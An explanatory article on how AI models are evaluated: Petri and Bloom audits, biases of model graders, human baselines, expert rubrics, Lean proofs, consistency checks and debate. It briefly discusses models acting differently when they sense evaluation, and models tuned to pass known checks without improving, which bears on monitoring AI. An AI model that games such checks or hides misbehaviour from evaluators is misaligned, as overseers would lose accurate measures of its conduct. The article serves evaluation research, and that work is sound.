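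To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten quirks. Bloom's scores separated nine of the quirky models from the ordinary versions. The tenth was prompted to promote itself, but the ordinary model did so about as often. The experiment shows that Bloom detects strong, deliberately prompted behavior, but not that it would correctly measure the rate of subtle flattery, since nobody knows the true rate.

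Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model graders. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. They had refined the grading prompts by studying these two models' failures, so other graders might do better with prompts of their own.

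A grader can be too lenient even if its scores correlate well with human scores. If it gave every conversation two points too few, the correlation would be perfect, but it would miss every conversation that people had scored 7 or 8, giving it a 5 or 6 instead. So Gupta and colleagues also checked which conversations fell in the low, middle and high ranges, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two extremes.

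Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together with edits to the old seeds, the classifier reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But in the more realistic scenarios, mundane details made opportunities for misbehavior harder to notice, and some models seem to have missed them. A drop in misbehavior between versions of Petri may therefore mean only that models noticed fewer opportunities to misbehave.

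Later in 2026, Anthropic released a third version of Petri, which incorporates Bloom and has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and harness. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

### What better generators can and can't fix

A better model should make fewer mistakes that are visible in a single test item, such as clumsy wording, a missing question or an obviously wrong label. Faults in the set as a whole are harder to fix because each item can look fine on its own.

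Model-written questions can cover too narrow a range of topics. When the reviewers of the 2022 questions had a 2024 model write new ones, the gap between a model's answers to human-written and model-written questions shrank to two or three points on average, but only after they told the generator which topics the human-written questions covered. Anthropic similarly found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at writing variations on a person's idea.

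A test's content also depends on which model writes it. When Gupta and colleagues had models write questions about politics, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Petri's simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A flattery test with users like these might include hundreds of thoughtful users and hardly any curt ones. Newer generators may write more varied tests, but an evaluator can find out only by looking at the whole set.

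A model that generates test items can't fix a wrong definition of the behavior being tested. If the evaluator defines flattery as agreeing with the user, the generator may write excellent items in which the user is right, and the grader will mark every honest "yes" as flattery. The two models will agree because both use the same wrong definition.

### Three ways to grade a reply

A model can grade replies to the returns-policy item against a reference answer, with a rubric or by comparing two replies. (Researchers often call a model grader a judge.)

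The reference answer might be that the return period can end before the parcel arrives, and the grader checks whether the reply makes this point in any wording. This check is narrow and leaves little to the grader's taste, but a reply that mentions the problem and then calls the policy perfect could still pass.

A rubric can cover more. It might give one point for spotting the problem, one for advising the owner to fix it before publishing, and one for not giving undeserved praise. The last criterion leaves more to the grader's judgement.

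In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two replies and picks the more honest one. This can reveal differences too small to change a rubric score, and it works well for ranking models. However, one reply wins even if both are flattering, so the result doesn't show whether either model is good enough.

### Position and length

When a grader compares two replies, their order can determine which one it picks. Evaluators test for this by showing the grader each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

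*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 graders as the gap between one position's share of wins and 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning and frontier models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 still missed the study's target of less than 5 points. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the texts affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, and 794 of those favored whichever text came second. The order affected only 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, and those leaned much less towards the second text.

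In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested older open models from four families as judges and found that swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

A common remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. This cancels the effect of position, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the grader had. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), position bias occurs mostly on pairs close in quality. An evaluator comparing two good models will have many such pairs, and therefore many ties.

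Graders also tend to favor longer replies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Some of this preference may be deserved, because a longer medical answer can be more complete. But they also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still scored highly when attached to unrelated questions, where completeness can't justify a high score.

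### Do models favor their own answers?

A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different graders ranked the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote it.

All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had a below-average bias of 0.97, even though it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, because the other graders usually ranked its answers highly too.

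The graders didn't know which model had written which answer. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Removing the rubric didn't help. The study can't show whose rankings were closest to the truth, because the doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers.

Grading with a different model from the same family doesn't remove the bias. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, no grader marked its own answers, but graders gave models from their own family 6.7 points more support than other graders gave the same models. Adjusting for blind human judgements of quality didn't reduce this gap. Text from the same family was easier for the grader to predict, and adjusting for that shrank the gap by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it. When Anthropic tested Petri, GPT-5 similarly rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other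 graders did.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers another explanation for some of the bias. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may accept its own answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and it would accept another model's wrong answer too. Measured self-preference on a set of maths problems fell by an average of almost 99% after the researchers allowed for how good each grader was. On MMLU, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

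*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tries to separate self-preference from differences in quality by comparing only answers that score equally well. Other models do the scoring, so the method works only if their errors don't favor one side. Scoring this way cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000–7,500 for people.

### Graders prefer models that make the same mistakes

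If graders accept mistakes they would make themselves, they should also favor other developers' models that make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. On questions with ten options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would by chance both be right on 81% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.1%. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.811) ÷ (1 − 0.811), or about 0.47. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than expected by chance. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The full version uses the probabilities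 the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

Nine graders marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each grader gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation arose because the similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

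Goel and colleagues also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions didn't seem to explain the increase. The evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and models from before 2025, and it compares stronger models with weaker ones instead of following models over time. If the trend has continued, though, graders have become worse at catching the mistakes that the best models still make.

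### When two graders agree

Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 replies as flattering or honest, and each gets 10 wrong. How much we can trust their agreement depends on whether they get the same replies wrong.

| Replies both get wrong | Replies they agree on | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated errors) | 82 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 90 | 5.6% |
| 10 (identical errors) | 100 | 10% |

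If two graders are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the verdicts they agree on are wrong 1.2% of the time, but if their errors are identical, the second grader adds nothing. Graders agree most often when their errors are identical, so an evaluator who treats high agreement as a sign of quality will prefer the most redundant pair.

Larger panels have the same problem. The formula for near-duplicate items also applies to graders, with the number of graders in place of both *n* and *m*. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but we would expect less than one such item if their errors were unrelated. Even with more graders, a panel with the same average correlation could not be equivalent to more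 than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent graders.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less correlation among ten open models, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent graders. But choosing graders from different model families or varying their prompt styles didn't eliminate the shared errors. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels from several families. Such panels make sense for diluting each model's preference for its own answers, but they can't replace a comparison with human labels.

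### How to check a model grader

Anthropic advises evaluators to calibrate model graders against experts' labels and report the agreement, to consider grading with a different model from the ones being tested, and to read a sample of transcripts.

For the flattery test, two people could each label the same 200 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts or the names of the models, and then settle their disagreements. Their initial agreement is worth reporting, because people find this sort of work hard too. The two annotators in the study by Awuni and colleagues agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. (On questions where even experts can't recognise a good answer, human labels are no longer a reliable standard.)

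Suppose the people call 40 replies flattering and 160 honest, and the grader's verdicts look like this:

| Grader's verdict | People say flattering | People say honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 30 | 8 |
| Honest | 10 | 152 |

The grader catches 75% of the flattery and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. These figures are more useful than its 91% agreement with the people, because a grader that called every reply honest would still agree with them on 80%.

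On this sample the two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the measured flattery rate is 19% when the true rate is 20%. They won't cancel for a model that flatters much less often. If only 2% of a new model's replies are flattering, then in a sample of 1,000 the grader will catch 15 of the 20 flattering replies and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 honest ones. The measured rate will be 6.4%, more than three times the true rate, and a tenfold improvement will look like a threefold one. The grader's mistakes, like wrong answer keys, matter more as models improve.

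The evaluator can correct for this if the grader's error rates stay the same:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

For the new model, this gives (0.064 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) = 2%. However, 8 false alarms in 160 replies are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 2% to 10%. If the true rate were 6%, the corrected flattery rate would be 0.6%. A test of a model that rarely flatters therefore needs a much larger sample of honest replies.

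Evaluators should also break down the grader's error rates by subject, length and the model that wrote the reply. If all eight false alarms are friendly replies that also mention the problem with the deadline, the grader is grading tone. If it wrongly flags 2% of honest replies from its own model family and 8% of those from a competitor's, it will make the competitor look worse than it is.

Deliberately flawed replies can test a grading model for particular weaknesses. If the evaluator deletes only the sentence about the deadline from an honest reply, the model's verdict should change. Adding three paragraphs of filler or a warm greeting to the original shouldn't change its mark. These tests take little work because the evaluator already knows what each edit should do. But real flattery may be subtler than an edited reply, so these tests don't replace the human-labelled sample.

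Checking that a grader gives the same score twice doesn't show that the score is right. Anthropic found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 when the same grader scored Petri transcripts twice, but a grader that repeats all its mistakes could reach a correlation of 1.

Evaluators need to repeat the whole check whenever they change the grader's model, prompt or rubric. They should also regrade the stored replies of earlier models so that the scores stay comparable, and have people label some replies from each new model.

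## How are answers checked when human judges fall short?

Checking a grader against human labels works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Experts may still recognise the best answer when they could no longer write it themselves, and software can check a proof that no mathematician could find. For some questions, though, nobody can tell which answer is right.

### Which humans?

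A claim that a model is "above human level" means little unless it specifies which people took the test, how much time they had, which tools they could use and how much they were paid.

GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The usual human baseline for Diamond is 65%, but that figure comes from the full GPQA, a larger set of 448 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the subject got 65% of the full set right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they identified afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average with full access to the web. Guessing would give 25%.

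The Diamond set keeps only the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The validators therefore score 100% on Diamond, and new experts would probably score somewhere between 65% and 100%. If an expert has a 90% chance of getting each question right in one half of the full set and a 40% chance in the other half, two experts would both be right on 81% of the easier half and 16% of the harder half. Most of the selected questions would then come from the easier half, and a new expert would get about 82% of the selected questions right. This estimate ignores the condition about non-experts, which favours harder questions. At 82%, Astra's lead would be 14 points instead of 31.

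Researchers also choose different populations to compare models with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the model with the same instructions and tools. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls human-level machine intelligence a "blurry" concept and warns that a sample of all ages and states of health, which would include babies, may be easier for AI to match. A hospital would want to compare AI with doctors instead.

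Evaluators often test whoever is available. For *Think Fast* (2026), researchers recruited people through their professional networks and used only the correct attempts to estimate how long each problem takes. About a third of the 733 attempts failed, so the hardest problems may take people longer than estimated.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why.

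### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made an unusual effort to find strong human competitors. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model.

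| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 | none | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | a week's notice of the issues | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 | about 3 hours of practice | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 points |

Everyone except the ordinary workers could also win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Testing only ordinary workers would have overstated AI's lead over the debaters by almost 80%. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament's top performers, even though half of them had held at least 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

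Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which wasn't statistically significant.

The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, under rules that stopped people from pasting in prepared text. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can write in a conversation. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether models make better arguments, though a charity choosing who should answer its online chat may not care.

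In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3p and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6p, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject. The researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect either effect, so whether AI was "above human" also depended on when they measured donations.

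### When experts can compare answers

Two good accountants would write different reports on the profits of the same concert tour, so an evaluator can't mark a report by matching it to an answer key. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, had experts compare pieces of work instead. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and are based on real work by people with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work.

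The best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professional. But experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If one piece of work in each pair were better, and experts' mistakes were independent, this would mean each expert picks the worse piece about 18% of the time. A model that did better work on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement is probably a difference in taste.

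A win rate measures which work the experts prefer, and they may prefer work that is wrong. A grader who doesn't recalculate the totals in two accounting reports could choose the neater one even if its profit figure is wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly strong on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points with a prompt that made it check its formatting, among other things. Before that, over half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares. A client would mind those squares too, so the gain was real, but it doesn't show that GPT-5's reports became more accurate.

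A win rate also counts every loss equally. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work catastrophic in about 3% of their ratings, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. They judged it bad in about 26%, and acceptable but weaker than the human's work in about half. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and thought GPT-5's work was better.

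The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

Expert comparisons are expensive. Each model produced three pieces of work for each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded each piece, for 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs about $86 at median wages. At that rate, testing one model would cost about $170,000, although experts probably work faster when they see a task again or rank several pieces together.

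Replacing the experts with a model is far cheaper. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval work and credited the AI that did the work with a task's full dollar value whenever it won or tied. Three model judges agreed with each other 72–77% of the time, but model judges can share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that the credited work was worth paying for.

GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Its prompts give the full context, which employees often have to find out for themselves. When the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

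Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a win rate has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the human work with a strong model's and keep comparing. The new win rate would no longer measure how a model compares with people, though, and the method still requires experts who can tell which work is better.

### Rubrics written by physicians

Experts can also write a rubric before they see any answers. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. A physician might give points for asking the baby's age and for saying that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care, and take points away for suggesting aspirin. A grader who isn't a doctor can then check an answer against each item separately.

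OpenAI's HealthBench applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write the conversations and about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

OpenAI also tested whether doctors could improve the models' answers. The doctors could raise the scores of answers from its September 2024 models, but not from its April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Doctors who wrote answers without a model's help scored lowest.

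It's unclear what the April result means. The answers may already have been so good that the doctors had nothing useful to add, or the doctors may have made improvements that the rubrics didn't reward, since a good point earns no credit if the rubric's author didn't think of it. To find out, other doctors could compare the edited and original answers without knowing which was which. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the test may suit models better than doctors.

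A high average can also hide dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that frontier models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that worst-case performance was still about a third lower. Adding up points causes a similar problem within a single answer, because a reply could meet nine of ten criteria but omit the advice to call an ambulance. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to answers that meet too few of them. This penalises thin answers, but an answer can still pass without including the most important point.

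In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on questions that clinicians ask. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the company's workspace for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Outside that workspace, the model scored 48.1, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. So about 11 points of its 15-point lead over the doctors came from the workspace. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, level with the doctors, and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1.

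The choice of cases probably worked against the models. About a third of the examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. However, OpenAI also built the benchmark and ran its own models on it. (Longer answers can collect more rubric points, but *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the official score adjusts for length.)

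### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Some answers need no expert to mark them. A program can test code that took days to write, although the tests can be wrong, as with SWE-bench. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean provide a stricter check. If someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, a small program called the kernel checks every step and either accepts or rejects the proof.

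Evaluators can use problems that nobody has solved if the proofs can be checked without an expert reading them. FrontierMath Erdős, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open conjectures, which Bloom chose from 652 for their mathematical interest and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of 72 hours of working time and $300, so a full run costs at most $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures.

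Models had already solved other open problems, but a list of successes makes it hard to tell how often they fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to "add some rigor" to the use of open problems. Anyone can see which 66 problems Astra didn't solve.

In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), who took this as a price per problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. If each attempt cost $2,000 and one in 20 succeeded, each solution would cost $40,000 on average.

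An unsolved problem has no answer that could leak into training data until someone solves it. By late October 2026, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. The latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI had evaluated by then was June, before any of those solutions appeared. Later models may have been trained on them.

### Does the proof answer the right question?

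Lean can verify that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgets to write "greater than 2" in the formal version, a model can disprove it in a few lines, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. Lean will correctly accept the disproof, but the real conjecture will still be open.

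A mathematician therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about OpenAI's ten results. Reading one statement takes much less work than checking a long proof. The comparison is safest before a model attempts the problem, which is possible when a benchmark uses fixed statements. In OpenAI's August release, the model translated its arguments into Lean after finding them. A model that writes its own formal statement may choose one it can prove, so that statement needs more careful reading.

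The kernel also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in published papers. Bloom's website had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. Quanta Magazine reports that he started the list in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems were already solved.

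A valid proof also doesn't show who found it. People helped prepare the manuscripts for OpenAI's ten results using the same model. The organisers of First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems released in February 2026, banned mathematical help from people because it would make it hard to tell how much of a proof was the model's work. First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to check without expert review.

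### Experiments and forecasts

Most questions outside mathematics have no equivalent of a proof checker. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised Astra's results but warned that they don't prove general scientific reasoning. Cancer research lacks the right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems that mathematics provides.

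An experiment can test a scientific proposal, but it is slower than a proof checker and can give wrong results. Suppose a model proposes 100 compounds, of which 2 work. The test detects 80% of the compounds that work, but gives a positive result for 5% of those that don't. On average, 1.6 working compounds and 4.9 useless ones will pass, so three-quarters of the apparent successes will be false. Repeating the test on the six or seven that passed would remove nearly all the useless ones, as long as their first results were due to chance. Evaluators should therefore plan to repeat positive tests before reporting a success rate.

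For forecasts, the evaluator only has to wait. A common way to mark them is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A single result therefore says little about the forecaster, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time.

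Telling two good forecasters apart takes many questions. Suppose every event in a test has a 70% chance of happening, and one model always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The better model's expected Brier score is lower by only 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 660 resolved questions. The questions also have to be independent, but one recession could settle dozens of economic questions at once.

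By the time many forecasts can be checked, the developer may have replaced the model. The evaluator could instead ask about events that have already happened but came after the model's training ended, as long as the model can't look them up. Some forecasts also change the outcome. If a model warns a shop owner that the shop will run out of lamps and the owner orders more, the shop doesn't run out, even though the warning was good.

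### Testing answers for consistency

When an evaluator can't check whether a model's answers are correct, they can still check whether the answers contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it won't. The true probabilities must sum to 100%, but these forecasts sum to 115%, so at least one forecast is off by at least 7.5 points, although the evaluator can't tell which.

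Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The evaluator finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way and looks for pairs or groups of answers that break the rule. They tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with four rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 100%.
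- Rewording a question mustn't change the forecast.
- Some quantities can move in only one direction. For example, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall from one year to the next.
- Conditional probabilities must follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives a shop a 20% chance of opening a second branch and a 50% chance of higher profits, and says that profits have an 80% chance of rising if the branch opens. The chance of both events is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. If profits do rise, the chance that the branch opened must be 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 32%.

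Fluri and colleagues measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The pair of forecasts that sum to 115% would score 0.15.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent on the three simpler rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. These models are old, and newer ones may well pass the simple checks almost every time. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks could still reveal errors in much better models.

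The method also finds mistakes in a chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win, so the rating should stay about the same. Across 400,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.5 in about 0.01% of cases, or roughly 40. In one game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after Black made that move, it put the chance at 0%. Even a beginner can see that the two estimates can't both be right.

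Such failures were rare, and giving Leela eight times as much search reduced their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that kept altering positions to make Leela less consistent found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model's answers are correct. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies the negation, rewording and Bayes rules, but its answers give no information about the future. A model can also be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time.

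Developers could also train a model to pass the known checks without making it more reliable. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. The prompt didn't reduce strong violations of the rewording rule or of Bayes' rule, which each rose by about five questions, though the rise may be noise. Evaluators should therefore keep some rules secret, as with any test set.

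### Can a weaker judge be helped?

A judge who can't answer a question might still be able to assess an argument about it. Researchers have proposed two main ways for models to help such a judge. In critique, a model lists the flaws in an answer and the judge decides whether they are real. In debate, two models argue for different answers, each pointing out the other's mistakes, and the judge picks a winner. Researchers hope that checking a specific objection is easier than judging the whole answer.

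Critique helps most when the judge can check the objections, for example by looking up a quoted passage or redoing one line of a calculation. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error. A critic points out 8 of the errors, but also raises plausible false objections to 18 of the 90 sound answers. A judge who can tell real objections from false ones 75% of the time will reject 6 of the bad answers and 4 or 5 of the good ones. About 4.5% of the accepted answers will then be wrong, down from 10%. If the judge only guesses which objections are real, about 7% of the accepted answers will be wrong, and 9 good answers will be rejected.

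To find out whether debate works, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They might let the debaters read a long story and give the judge only a question about it. The judge's accuracy then needs comparing with several baselines:

- The judge's accuracy alone shows whether debate helped at all.
- The judge's accuracy with one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time, shows whether the second debater adds anything.
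- The debating model's own accuracy shows whether it would have been better just to accept its answer.

Debate can improve a judge's accuracy and still leave the judge less accurate than the debating model. If a judge is right 60% of the time alone and 75% with debate, but the model is right 90% of the time without debate, the judge would do better by simply trusting the model. Debate would then be worth using only where there is reason to think the model might mislead the judge or be wrong more often than usual.

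The persuasion study gives some reason to doubt that people can judge models' arguments unaided. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). Feeling that one had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

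However, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test debate. Their participants had no opponent to point out false claims, and they discussed political positions instead of questions with known answers. The results do suggest limiting how much each debater can write. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, a lot for a judge to verify, while the slowed-down AI made about 12.

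An opponent helps only if it notices the mistake. Two copies of the same model may share a misconception, and then neither will challenge it. Goel and colleagues found that strong models tend to make similar mistakes even when they come from different developers.

A judge that does well on questions with known answers may not do as well on questions that nobody can answer, which are the ones evaluators most need help with. The test questions may be easier to judge because people were able to answer them. Researchers could check for this by making the test questions harder in stages and measuring how quickly the judge's accuracy falls.

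### Comparing the methods

An evaluator can often combine several of these methods. If a model forecasts a shop's Christmas sales, the evaluator can check in November whether the forecasts contradict each other and in January whether they were accurate. For a mathematical result, Lean can check the proof while a mathematician reads only the statement.

| Method | What a good result establishes | Main cost | What it leaves out |
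|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | The model did better than these people under these conditions | Finding and paying skilled people | How people would do with more time or better tools |
| Blind expert comparison | Experts prefer the model's work | Experts' time, over an hour per comparison in GDPval | Errors that experts miss |
| Expert-written rubric | The answer contains what the experts listed | Writing criteria for every case | Good points that nobody listed |
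| Program tests | The code works in the cases tested | Writing thorough tests | Untested cases, and work that a program can't check |
| Formal proof | The formal statement is true | Translating the problem, and running many failed attempts | Whether the statement matches the problem, and most questions outside mathematics |
| Experiment | The proposal worked under the conditions tested | Laboratory time and repeats | Anything too slow or dangerous to try |
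| Resolved forecasts | The model's probabilities were accurate on these questions | Waiting, and collecting hundreds of questions | The distant future, and forecasts that change the outcome |
| Consistency test | Very little, but a failure proves that at least one answer is wrong | Computing time, and checking that the questions are really related | Errors that are consistent |
| Critique or debate | The judge became more accurate on questions with known answers | The judge's time and several baselines | Mistakes that the models share, and questions much harder than those tested |
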